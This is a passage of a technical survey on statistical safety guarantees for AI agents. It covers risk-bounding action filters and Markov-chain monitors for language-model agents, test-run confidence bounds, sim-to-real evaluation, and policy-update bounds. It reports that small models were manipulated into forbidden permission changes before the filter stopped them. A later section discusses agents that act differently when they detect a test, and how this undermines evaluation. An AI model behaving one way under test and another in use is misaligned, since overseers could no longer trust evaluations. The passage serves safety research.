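Baheri and Wei's design procedure starts by permitting everything, then forbids one action in one state at a time. It favours forbidding actions that add the most risk and that a competent agent would rarely use, and it stops once U is within the risk limit. The procedure always finds a filter that meets the limit, because permitting only HALT has a risk of zero, but that filter may not be the most permissive one. By contrast, the robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues admits every policy that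 is safe under all the probabilities it allows for. However, their statistical guarantee uses samples collected to a plan, usually in a simulator, while Baheri and Wei's works with logs from an agent whose actions nobody directed.

### Actions that never appear in the logs

A dangerous action may be missing from the logs because the logged agent was careful, so an action's absence is not evidence that it is safe. If the logged robot never used the ledge, the confidence set for that action includes a distribution in which the robot always falls. The upper bound on the probability of a fall is then 1, so the filter has to block the action.

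So nobody has to cause accidents to collect data. But the engineers had to supply the information that the ledge is dangerous, which they did by listing a fall as a possible outcome. If they had left it off the list, logging a careful robot would never have revealed the mistake.

### Checking the bound on a grid

In the 49-cell grid with the unsafe block in the middle, moves slip with probability 0.16 and a task lasts 16 steps. Baheri and Wei knew the true probabilities, so they could compare the bound with the exact worst-case risk. They set a risk limit of 0.10 and built a filter from 12,000 logged episodes. The filter certified a worst-case risk of 0.072, and the true worst case was 0.009. An adversarial policy reached the block in 1.0% of 40,000 episodes, close to the true worst case.

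More data tightens the bound. For the same filter, the certified risk fell from 0.189 with 3,000 episodes to 0.023 with 120,000. Fixing n in advance wastes data. The filter forbade 50.5% of state-action pairs, but would have forbidden 25.5% if it could have used every logged outcome.

They then repeated the procedure on 100 independent datasets of 2,500 episodes and 100 of 12,000. The true worst-case risk was below the certified risk every time. A 95% confidence level would have allowed up to about five failures per hundred, but having no failures is unsurprising because the certified risk was, on average, at least nine times the true risk.

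### Five filters for a file system

The task in the simulated file system is to make an authorised change in the protected directory after getting confirmation. Harm includes writing or deleting there with write access gained before confirmation. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a scripted agent that never did this. Baheri and Wei built five filters from such logs and averaged the results over 200 repetitions.

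| Filter | Certified risk | Risk under an adversarial policy | State-action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids anything seen fewer than 10 times | None given | 0 | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate of the probabilities | 0 | 0 | 8.3% |
| Treats logged frequencies as exact | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Certifies only the logged agent | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Baheri and Wei's filter | 0 | 0 | 4.2% |

A competent agent succeeded 99% of the time behind each filter, so its success rate did not show that two of the filters offered no protection. The filter that treated logged frequencies as exact gave the unseen hazards a probability of zero.

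The certified risk of Baheri and Wei's filter is zero to two decimal places, although its confidence sets allow for errors. This suggests that the roughly four pairs it forbids block every listed route to harm. If so, the filter works here much like a classical shield, which depends on what can happen but not how often, and the grid is the better test of the statistical part of the method.

### Seven agents behind one filter

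Baheri and Wei next put seven agents behind a filter built from the scripted agent's logs. One was the scripted agent itself, and the other six were three small open language models (Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters), each run at two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and at 0 it always picks the most probable one. Each agent ran for 150 episodes, and the researchers tried to manipulate it in 39 of them. The table shows five of the seven agents.

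| Agent | Unsafe, no filter | Unsafe, filter | Success, no filter | Success, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5B, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3B, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7B, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| 7B, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

Without the filter, the highest unsafe rate among the seven agents was 84.7%. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes was unsafe, which puts the agents' average unsafe rate below 0.29% at a 95% confidence level.

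At temperature 0, the 7B model was unsafe only when the researchers manipulated it, which worked in 31 of the 39 episodes. The filter stopped all 31 and left the success rate unchanged. The 3B model did better with the filter. It tended to change permissions before getting confirmation, but when the system blocked that call and prompted it again, it often went back and got the confirmation. It could not have done so if the system had halted at the first forbidden call.

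A filter cannot make an agent competent. At temperature 0, the 1.5B model always began with the forbidden permission change and never completed the task. Every episode ended in a safe halt.

These models are far weaker than current agents. In principle the theorem also holds for stronger agents, because it covers the worst permitted policy. But a more capable agent may find effects of its tools that the engineers left out of their facts and lists, and these experiments did not test for that.

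### Do the chosen facts suffice?

The first assumption is the weakest, because engineers can easily overlook a fact that matters. Baheri and Wei test it by checking whether the previous state helps predict the next state when the current state and action are already known. If it does, the facts are insufficient.

The test found no problem in any of the 160 state-action pairs it could check on the grid or the 15 it could check in the file system. When the researchers deliberately removed the fact about confirmation, the test caught the mistake, rejecting 4 of 7 pairs.

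Passing the test proves much less. The test covered under a sixth of the file system's 96 state-action pairs. It can check only pairs with plenty of data, and the dangerous ones never appear in the logs. It also looks back only one state, so it can miss a dependence on something earlier. Adding the previous action to the comparison left too little data to check any pair on the grid.

Baheri and Wei's allowance for slightly insufficient facts, which adds at most Tη/2 to the bound, is hard to use in practice. On the grid, T is 16 and the certified risk of 0.072 is 0.028 below the limit, so η must be at most 0.0035 to guarantee staying within it. The largest difference their test measured was 0.136, which is pure sampling noise because the grid satisfies the assumption exactly. Taken at face value, that difference would add more than 1 to the bound. Logs of this size are therefore too noisy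 to confirm that η is small enough.

The system must also determine the facts correctly. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) contrasts a cap on payments, which software can check exactly, with a ban on emailing personal information, which needs a judge that can make mistakes. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a shield in which a second language model turns the task description and tool outputs into the events that the shield tracks. This lets the shield use more kinds of facts, but if the model mislabels one event, the shield can end up in the wrong state and its rules may permit a harmful action.

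### Other Markov models of language-model agents

Baheri and Wei's first assumption concerns only the environment, so the agent's choices may depend on its history in any way. Several other projects fit a single Markov chain to the agent and environment together, so they also have to assume that the agent's choices depend only on the current state.

That is a much stronger assumption, and there is evidence against it. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) measured how earlier turns of a conversation affect a language model's behaviour. The latest turn mattered most, but turns two and three steps back still had an effect.

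In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tested the Markov assumption on tool-using agents. They recorded 357 runs of Claude Sonnet and sorted each step into five risk levels, from safe to violated. A statistical test rejected the assumption (p < 0.001). Their model predicted the next risk level correctly 75.3% of the time using one past state, 81.6% using two, and 83.6% using three.

They kept the simpler chain because it worked as an alarm. It detected 94.7% of the violating runs in the test data and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe ones, and a version that used two past states did no better. The simpler chain is a reasonable choice for an alarm, which only has to separate risky runs from safe ones, but it would not be enough for a proved bound.

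Their data also show that risk estimates can mislead when the state omits something important, in this case the type of task. With all tasks pooled, a "mild" state appeared more dangerous than a "critical" one, with a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps against 29.5%. This happened because mild states were common in communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation, while critical states occurred in all types of task. In separate chains for each type, higher risk levels were more dangerous, as expected.

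The same chain implies that every agent eventually commits a violation, because Dhodapkar and Pishori's model has no state for a finished task. Only 3% of the debugging runs actually ended in a violation. Baheri and Wei's model avoids this implication by including a safe final state and a time limit.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses yes-or-no facts much as Baheri and Wei do, but learns one chain for the agent and environment together. Its monitor intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe drops too low. For a simulated household agent, the strictest setting cut unsafe runs from 40.6% to 2.6%, but task completion fell from 59.4% to 10.4%. When the monitor warned the agent instead of stopping it, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and task completion was 47.7%.

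Wang and colleagues call the monitor "policy-agnostic", meaning it can be applied to any kind of agent. But the learned chain reflects the behavior of the agent that was logged, so a new agent needs new data. Even the same agent may act differently once the monitor intervenes, and Ray proves that logs collected without a filter may not show how an agent will behave with one. Baheri and Wei's bound avoids both problems because it does not depend on predicting the agent's behavior.

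Wang and colleagues also calculate that a formal guarantee would need between 185 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the task and the type of guarantee. They used 30, so their experiments show that the monitor is useful but do not certify it. They name the Markov assumption as a primary threat to their results and note that their statistical bounds do not cover badly chosen facts.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) keeps the agent's choices separate from the environment's responses, as Baheri and Wei do. It learns an MDP while the agent runs and repeatedly checks that model with Storm. But it uses the observed frequencies without a confidence set, so its results are estimates.

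*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) tests the chain more carefully, using 15 generated datasets in which the next state depended on the last two. A common check, comparing the predicted and observed times to success, accepted the chain on all 15. A direct comparison between models with one and two past states rejected it on all 15. A chain can therefore predict how long tasks take and still be wrong about how they unfold. The evidence for the method so far comes from synthetic and controlled data, not from raw runs of agents on standard benchmarks.

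Some researchers want software, rather than engineers, to choose the states. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to simplify recorded runs and then learns the states from the patterns that remain. *ReGA* (2025) groups a model's internal representations into states, so the result depends on that model and loses the main advantage of Baheri and Wei's approach. Learning the states would also require logs other than those used to certify the filter, because under Baheri and Wei's theorem an operator can choose the filter after seeing the logs but must fix the facts beforehand.

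## What can be guaranteed from test runs alone?

Suppose a tester can only run the policy, with no model of the environment, no access to the network and no filter to put in front of it. A fixed policy in a fixed environment has the same probability p of failing on every run, whatever network it uses. If the runs are also independent, they behave like tosses of a biased coin, and the same mathematics gives a bound on p.

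The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls as p rises, and it reaches 5% at

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If p is above u, the chance of n clean runs is less than 5%, so u is an upper bound on p at the 95% confidence level. Baheri and Wei's bound of 2% from 150 clean runs comes from this formula.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on p at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
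| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% |

For large n the bound is close to 3/n, so ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. At a minute per run, that is nearly six years. Short tests prove very little. The robot that always crosses the ledge falls in a tenth of its runs, yet has a 12% chance of getting through 20 without a fall.

On the other hand, this theorem assumes less about the environment than the earlier ones did, because it doesn't use states. The calculated range was wrong when ice on the ledge was missing from the robot's MDP. But test runs on randomly chosen days include ice as often as it really occurs, so they give a correct bound even if nobody records the weather.

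### Some failures, and average scores

Clopper and Pearson published the general version in 1934. After k failures in n runs, their upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have exactly a 5% chance. For one fall in 20 runs, that means solving

(1 − p)²⁰ + 20p(1 − p)¹⁹ = 0.05,

which gives 21.6%. One fall in 50 runs gives 9.1%.

Many tests produce a score instead of a pass or fail. If every score lies between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound on the true average. With probability at least 1 − δ,

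true average ≥ observed average − (b − a) · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For example, if 200 runs with scores between 0 and 1 average 0.90, then with δ = 0.05 the last term is 0.087. The true average is therefore at least 0.81, with 95% confidence.

Hoeffding's bound uses only the range of possible scores and ignores how much the actual scores vary. If all 200 runs scored a perfect 1, it would still subtract 0.087 from the average. For pass/fail scores, the exact formula would subtract only 0.015.

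### Accepting or rejecting a sealed policy

A vendor may protect its work by supplying a trained policy only as a sealed program or an online service. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance test for such policies. An episode counts as a failure if the agent does not complete the task or if its total safety cost exceeds a budget set by the buyer. Incomplete tasks count as failures because an agent could otherwise avoid every safety violation by ending the episode at once. The buyer accepts the policy only if the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its failure probability is at most 5%.

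GS and colleagues trained 12 policies, one for each combination of three simulated robots and four training methods, and ran each policy for 10,000 episodes. Only two policies passed. The table shows half the results. PPO and TRPO are standard training methods, and "with penalty" means that training also penalised safety costs.

| Policy | Task not completed | Over safety budget | Either | Upper bound | Verdict |
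|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | Reject |
| Walker, TRPO with penalty | 0.8% | 0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | Accept |
| Car, PPO | 0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.4% | Reject |
| Car, TRPO with penalty | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | Reject |
| Point robot, PPO | 0% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 11.3% | Reject |
| Point robot, TRPO with penalty | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | Accept |

A buyer who looked only at task completion would have accepted the first walker, which broke its safety budget in nearly every episode.

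The verdicts depend heavily on that budget. It was 100 per episode, although the penalised policies had trained with a cost limit of 25. In a set of tests with small disturbances, the accepted point robot's upper bound averaged 3.3% with a budget of 100 and 47.5% with a budget of 25.

The researchers also added noise to the policy's observations and to its actions, in nine combinations of 10,000 episodes each. To make all nine bounds hold together at 90% confidence, they used a Bonferroni correction, giving each bound a ninth of the allowed error and computing it at 98.9% confidence. The accepted point robot failed in only 3.0% of episodes with the highest setting of action noise, but in 38.9% with the middle setting of random observation noise.

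The same robot passed all nine tests with bounded disturbances meant to represent an attacker. Those disturbances did much less damage than ordinary random noise at a similar setting, so the result is little evidence of how the robot would perform against a capable attacker.

The car in the table shows how chance can change a verdict. The buyer would reject it without noise, when it failed in 4.60% of episodes, but accept it with strong action noise, when it failed in 4.35%. The noise probably did not make the car safer, since two samples of 10,000 episodes often differ by that much by chance. The car's true failure probability is also close to the threshold, so a small difference can change the verdict.

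The bounds on reward were mostly too loose to be useful. The accepted point robot earned 21.7 on average, but the lower bound from Hoeffding's inequality was only −278. The gap of 300 implies that the calculation used a reward range of 20,000. With that range, narrowing the gap to 1 would take 900 million episodes. The same gap matters less for the accepted walker, which averaged about 2,880 and still had a guarantee of 2,580.

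### Stopping early

The bounds above require the tester to fix the number of runs before seeing any results. GS and colleagues list how many runs it takes to certify a failure probability of at most 5% at 90% confidence: 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two, and 1,202 with 50. A tester who starts with 45 runs and carries on to 77 if one fails gives a bad policy an extra chance to pass. A policy that fails in very slightly more than 5% of runs has a 9.9% chance of passing after 45 runs. A second look at 77 runs raises that chance to 14.5%, and a third at 105 raises it to about 18%.

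Sequential tests allow any number of looks. Suppose the tester wants to show that p is below 5%. The tester starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.025 after each clean run and by 0.525 after each failure, and stops when it reaches 20. If p is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is

0.95 × 1.025 + 0.05 × 0.525 = 1,

and if p is higher, the average is below 1. So for any policy that ought to fail the test, the score is never negative and never rises on average. The danger level V in a reach-avoid certificate had the same properties, and the same argument applies here: the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The tester can therefore check it after every run and still have 95% confidence.

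Because of this freedom, the sequential test needs 122 clean runs, while a test of fixed length needs only 59. But a single failure ruins the 59-run test, whereas the sequential test can make up for one with about 26 extra clean runs.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use the same idea to decide whether a new robot policy is better than an old one. In each round, both policies run once, and the new one receives a score r₁ and the old one a score r₀, both between 0 and 1. The test then multiplies its running total by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where the stake ξ may depend only on earlier rounds. If the new policy is no better, the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

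One study replayed existing comparisons of robot-arm policies on ten household tasks, with 200 simulated or 50 real runs per policy and task. With pass/fail scores, sequential methods needed 25–35% fewer simulated runs and 16–25% fewer real ones. With partial credit for completed subtasks, they needed about 70% fewer simulated runs and about 45% fewer real ones.

Partial credit shows which policy makes more progress on average, but that policy might not finish the task more often. In one comparison, where a real robot cut an apple, partial-credit scores were enough to distinguish the policies after 29 rounds, while pass/fail scores were still not enough after 50.

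The reduction in runs also depends on the fixed test used for comparison. Snyder and colleagues compared policies from two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and DDPG, on seven simulated control tasks. Their test needed 894 runs in total, compared with 14,000 for the fixed test. The reduction was this large only because the fixed test allowed 1,000 runs per policy on every task, far more than most of the comparisons required.

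### Adding simulated runs

Testing a policy on a real robot is slow and expensive, while simulated runs are inexpensive but may be inaccurate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, by Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), combines the two by running some situations both ways. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 2,000 simulated situations. The tester also runs 60 of those situations on the real robot, and the policy succeeds in 75% of them, compared with 82% of the same 60 in simulation. The simulator overestimates success by 7 points on those 60, so the corrected estimate for the policy is 73%.

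The correction is uncertain because it comes from only 60 pairs, so the method helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. For one policy, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 objects tested both ways and 700 more in simulation only, the width of the 90% confidence interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.16, which reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%. When the researchers left out that policy's hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about zero and the simulator no longer helped.

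The guarantee assumes that the real and simulated situations come from the same distribution. In these experiments, the extra simulated objects came from online libraries of 3D models, so the assumption held only roughly.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators without needing matched pairs. Its method is a sequential test for the average score, in which simulators help choose the stakes. Before each real run, the method combines the predictions of many simulators, giving more weight to those that have predicted well so far. Only the real result changes the running total, and the argument about multipliers works for any stake chosen in advance. The interval therefore stays valid even if the simulators are bad, though it may be wider.

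In tests that included a humanoid robot following commands and a four-legged robot recovering from a shove, the intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those of nine other methods. They were 32% narrower with at most 30 real runs, and only 10% narrower with at most ten. With a deliberately biased set of simulators, the intervals were still 22.9% narrower on average, but the results varied so much that the simulators probably made some of them worse.

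### Statistical model checking

COOL-MC's exact model checking needs a finite MDP. Statistical model checking samples runs instead. A program checks each run against a formal requirement, and one of the bounds above converts the number of violations into a guarantee. This also works with continuous states, as long as someone can simulate the system.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) make such a check part of training in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*. Their program trains a network on a set of starting states and disturbances, then tests it on new random ones. If any run fails, by breaking a safety limit or earning too little reward, the program adds that case to the training set, retrains the network and restarts the check from zero. If no run fails, the probability that another random run would fail is at most 1%, at 99% confidence.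 By the formula for clean runs, 459 runs without a failure are enough to establish this bound.

After each success, the program enlarges the region of starting states and repeats the process. For a pole balanced on a cart, the final region had 6.14 times the volume of one certified mathematically for a simple linear controller. For a quadrotor drone, it had 224 times the volume. The drone's figure is larger because the drone has 12 state variables and the cart has four. Both regions are about 57% wider per variable than the certified ones.

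Curcio and colleagues ran the same check on four policies trained with versions of soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method. The four had reached similar rewards in training, but none passed. Even in the smaller regions, they broke a safety limit in 2.6–13.7% of runs on the cart and 5.3–47.6% on the drone.

Recorded trajectories can also yield a guarantee when the tester knows neither the policy nor the environment's probabilities. *Finding Safe Zones of Markov Decision Processes Policies* (Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz, 2023) bounds the chance that a run ever leaves a given set of states. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 runs are enough to estimate this chance to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, however many states there are. Finding the smallest set that the agent rarely leaves is much harder. Cohen and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even if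 the transition probabilities under the agent's policy are known and each run has only two steps. The set their algorithm finds may be slightly more than twice as large as the smallest one, and the chance of leaving it may be slightly more than twice the allowed chance.

### Using runs of a different policy

Sometimes a new policy is too risky to test, but logs of an older one exist. Off-policy evaluation estimates how the new policy would have done by giving each logged run a weight, equal to its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The environment's factors are the same in both probabilities and cancel, so the weight is

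[ π(a₀ | h₀) / μ(a₀ | h₀) ] × [ π(a₁ | h₁) / μ(a₁ | h₁) ] × …,

where π is the new policy and μ here stands for the old one. The tester can compute this without knowing how the environment works.

The weight on each logged run is a product with one factor per step, so estimates can become much less accurate as runs get longer. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions by tossing a fair coin at every step, and the new one always takes the first. A logged run of ten steps gets a weight of 1,024 if the old policy took the first action every time, and 0 otherwise. Only about one run in 1,024 gets a nonzero weight, and with 20 steps it is about one in a million. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the mean squared error can grow in proportion to 2ᴴ, where H is the number of steps.

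Weighting each reward only by the actions that came before it does not always reduce the variance, as *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows. If there are finitely many states, a better remedy is to estimate how often the new policy would visit each state at each step. *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Yin and Wang, 2020) proves that if the set of actions is also finite, the error of such a method eventually grows only as H²/n, where n is the number of logged runs. A language-model agent's transcripts form a very large set of states, and *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) states that exponential growth is unavoidable for such sets without further assumptions.

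### What voids the bound

Runs count separately toward the bound only if they are independent. Suppose a robot completes 30 runs without falling in each of ten randomly chosen buildings. If the building alone determines whether it falls, the tester has ten independent results instead of 300, and the bound is 25.9% instead of 1%. Running a language model 300 times on one task with a fixed random seed is even worse, because it repeats the same run 300 times.

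The bound covers only situations drawn the same way as the tests, so it may not hold when deployment conditions differ. In Curcio and colleagues' experiments, a network from the first stage of training passed the check in simulation for its smaller region but failed to balance the pole on a real cart. Networks trained with added noise and on the full region did much better.

A bound from test runs applies only to the network that produced them. Even a little retraining can change p by any amount, so the count of runs has to start again from zero after each update. If a vendor runs the policy as an online service, the buyer may not know that it has been updated.

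Choosing the best of many policies using the same test runs can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose a developer tests 100 policies for 59 runs each, and every policy has a 5% failure rate. Each has a 4.8% chance of passing all its runs, so there is a 99% chance that at least one will. The developer can test the chosen policy again on fresh runs, or divide the allowed chance of a false guarantee by 100, which raises the requirement from 59 clean runs per policy to 149.

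Repeating the verification causes the same problem, even with fresh runs each time. In Curcio and colleagues' procedure, each check has up to a 1% chance of passing a bad network. If training produced 20 bad networks in a row, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 18%. To keep 99% confidence overall, the program would have to divide the 1% among all its checks.

An agent can behave differently when it detects a test, because its policy can respond to anything in its history. Suppose a robot takes the detour when its camera shows an engineer with a clipboard, and the ledge otherwise. Its estimated failure probability from tests will be near 2%, while in use it is 10%, and more tests will only make the wrong estimate more precise. This can happen without any intent to deceive, for example if the robot learned different habits in the laboratory.

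There is evidence that language models can recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes simple classifiers that read the internal activations of six models. For every model, a classifier given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time. This shows that the models represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt, but not that they act on it.

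*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment that comes closer to showing an effect on behaviour. When researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from saying that it might be in a test, it became more likely to take misaligned actions in some scenarios designed to encourage them. The steering may also have changed the model in other ways, so the result does not measure the effect of test awareness alone.

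Reading a model's output is not a reliable way to check whether it recognises a test, because it may do so without saying so. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found very few remarks about being tested in its own tests, but treats that count as a lower bound for this reason. Baheri and Wei's bound avoids this problem because it covers every agent that respects the filter, including one that recognises tests. A tester without such a filter could sample runs from real use, where there is no test to detect, but any failures would do real harm.

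## What is guaranteed when training changes the policy?

A bound from test runs applies only to the policy that produced them, so testing normally has to start over after each update. But if an update changes the action probabilities only slightly, the old runs still provide some evidence about the new policy. One theorem limits how much more likely a failure can become, and another limits how much reward the agent can lose.

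### How much likelier can a failure become?

Suppose that, after any history, the new policy never gives an action more than α times its old probability. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the environment's factors and the policy's. The environment's factors stay the same, and each of the policy's factors grows by at most α. A trajectory with T actions therefore becomes at most α^T times as likely. The probability of an event is the sum over the trajectories that contain it, so for any event within T steps,

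new probability ≤ α^T × old probability.

The proof doesn't use a model of the environment or any property of the network. But the factor grows quickly. With α = 1.1 and T = 50, it is about 117, so if the old policy fails 0.1% of the time, the theorem guarantees only that the new one fails at most 11.7% of the time.

The true figure is usually much lower, because action probabilities must add up to 1 and so cannot all rise. Suppose training moves the coin-tossing robot's probability of choosing the ledge from 0.5 to 0.55. The ledge becomes 1.1 times as likely, while the detour becomes less likely. Over ten moves, the theorem bounds the chance of a fall at 2.59 × 7.3%, or 18.9%, but the true chance is 7.6%. Much of the excess comes from counting ten moves when most episodes end after one or two. Applying the factor of 1.1 only to the moves in each path lowers the bound to 8.3%.

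If the old policy gave an action probability zero, the new policy must too, whatever α is. A robot that always took the detour could never try the ledge, so the theorem permits a change only if the old policy is somewhat random.

A language model chooses its output one token at a time, and a run can easily contain 1,000 tokens. To keep the factor below 10 over such a run, no token's probability could rise by more than 0.23%. If each action is a whole tool call and the run has ten calls, each call's probability could rise by up to 26%.

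### Training within the limit

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, turn the ratio bound into a training method:

1. Run a base policy many times and compute an upper bound ε on its failure probability.
2. Choose the highest acceptable failure probability, and find the largest α that keeps ε·α^T below it.
3. Train a new policy for the task, but before each action, replace its action probabilities with the closest ones that respect α.

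The third step takes milliseconds and uses only the two policies' outputs. It assumes that both policies draw their actions from normal distributions. This is common in robot control, but it means the step does not apply to agents that choose between tool calls.

One set of base runs covers every policy within the limit, so testers don't have to divide the allowed error among successive versions, as they would if they tested each version separately. This works because α is always measured against the base policy. If it were measured against the previous version instead, ten updates that each raised an action's probability by 10% could bring it to 2.6 times its original value.

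In the experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal within a time limit without touching a hazard. From about 10,000 runs, Cloete and colleagues bounded the base policy's failure probability at 0.9%, with a one in ten million chance of error. To keep T small, they made each step ten times as long as the simulator's default and cut the time limit from 100 steps to 21, since the average run took only 14. With a failure limit of 10%, the shorter time limit raises the permitted α from about 1.02 to 1.12.

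At α = 1.12 the new policy reached the goal in 13.7 steps on average instead of 14.0. So the operator would accept a guarantee eleven times weaker in return for a 2.1% gain in speed. By α = 1.25 the guaranteed figure had reached 100%. Over the same range, bounds from 1,000 test runs of each new policy stayed at about 2.5%. (They start above 0.9% at least partly because they rest on a tenth as many runs.)

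The robot stayed safe well beyond the point where the theorem gives a useful guarantee. With α = 100, a policy trained within the limit took 12.0 steps and had a test bound of about 2.5%. A policy trained without regard to the hazard and adjusted afterward to respect α = 100 took 11.3 steps but failed far more often. The good result at α = 100 could only have been established by testing, and it covers one robot on one task.

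### Comparing two policies' rewards

The ratio bound treats every trajectory as a possible failure, but a more precise comparison is possible for average reward. A reward t steps ahead is discounted by multiplying it by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A policy's return is its expected total of discounted rewards. Let V(s) be the old policy's return from state s, and Q(s, a) the return from taking action a in s and then following the old policy. The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better a is than what the old policy does on average in s.

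Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved what researchers now call the performance difference lemma:

new return − old return = the average, over runs of the new policy, of A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + …

The proof uses the fact that A(sₜ, aₜ) is the average of rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), where rₜ is the reward at step t. If we multiply this expression by γ^t and add up the steps, each V term except −V(s₀) cancels with one from the next step. This leaves the run's total discounted reward minus V(s₀). Over runs of the new policy, the total discounted reward averages to the new return, and V(s₀) averages to the old return because both policies start from the same states.

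The robot example gives a simple check, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −0.1 per move and no discounting. If the old policy always takes the ledge, V(start) is 0.80. Taking the detour once and then the ledge earns 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.49 × 0.80 = 0.792, so the detour's advantage is −0.008. A robot that always takes the detour makes 1.96 moves on average, so its return should differ from the old policy's by 1.96 × (−0.008) = −0.016. Its return is 0.784, which matches 0.80 − 0.016.

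If the new policy's average advantage is at least zero in every state, the lemma guarantees that the return doesn't fall. This condition is hard to meet with a neural network, because the advantages are estimates and an update that helps in one state can hurt in another. The change in return then depends on how often the new policy visits the states where the update hurts, but the available data come from the old policy.

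### The trust region bound

Training methods get round this by computing a surrogate gain. It adds up the same advantages, with actions from the new policy but states from runs of the old one. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, bound the error of this substitution. Let d be the largest change in the policy in any state, measured as half the sum of the absolute changes in action probabilities. Let M be the largest advantage, ignoring sign. Then

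new return − old return ≥ surrogate gain − 4γMd² / (1 − γ)².

The proof runs the two policies side by side:

1. In every state, the old policy's advantages average to zero. The new policy's action probabilities differ by at most 2d in total, so its average advantage lies between −2dM and 2dM.
2. Give both runs the same luck from the environment, and match their random choices so that, in a shared state, they pick different actions with probability at most d. After t steps they have separated with probability at most td.
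3. Until they separate they are in the same state, and the surrogate makes no error. Afterwards, their average advantages differ by at most 4dM. The error at step t is therefore at most td × 4dM.
4. The sum of tγ^t over all t is γ/(1 − γ)², which gives the penalty.

The surrogate gain is roughly proportional to d and the penalty to d², so a small enough step in a direction that raises the surrogate must improve the policy. Kakade and Langford had already proved a bound of this form for mixtures, which follow the old policy most of the time and an improved one otherwise, but their steps are tiny. With returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and an average advantage of 0.1, their rule takes one action in 4,000 from the improved policy and guarantees a gain of 0.00125. Schulman and colleagues extended the result to any new policy, which avoids having to keep every earlier network,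 as a mixture requires.

Their bound is also very demanding. Take γ = 0.99, M = 1 and a policy change of d = 0.01. The penalty is

4 × 0.99 × 1 × 0.01² / 0.01² = 3.96.

By step 1 of the proof, the surrogate gain is at most 2dM/(1 − γ), which is 2. Even in the best case, then, the theorem guarantees only that the return will not fall by more than 1.96. This adds almost nothing to the lemma and step 1, which already rule out a fall of more than 2. To guarantee any improvement, d would have to be below about 0.005, and much smaller for a surrogate gain of ordinary size. As with the ratio bound, long tasks make the guarantee empty. With γ = 0.9, which corresponds to a shorter task, the same change of 0.01 has a penalty of only 0.036, against a possible gain of 0.2.

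Failures can also become more frequent even when return is guaranteed to rise, as when the robot switches from the detour to the ledge. One remedy is to apply the same mathematics to a cost, such as 1 for a fall. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) uses trust region steps for problems with separate limits on expected cost. Cloete and colleagues object that such methods limit a discounted average, while many applications need a bound on the probability of failure. With γ = 0.99, discounting makes a fall at step 100 count as only 0.37 of a fall.

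### What training programs do instead

Schulman and colleagues' practical algorithm, TRPO, departs from their theorem in three ways. It replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the size of each step, because the theorem's penalty leads to "prohibitively small steps". It limits the average change in the policy over the states visited, instead of the largest change in any state. It also treats estimated advantages as if they were exact.

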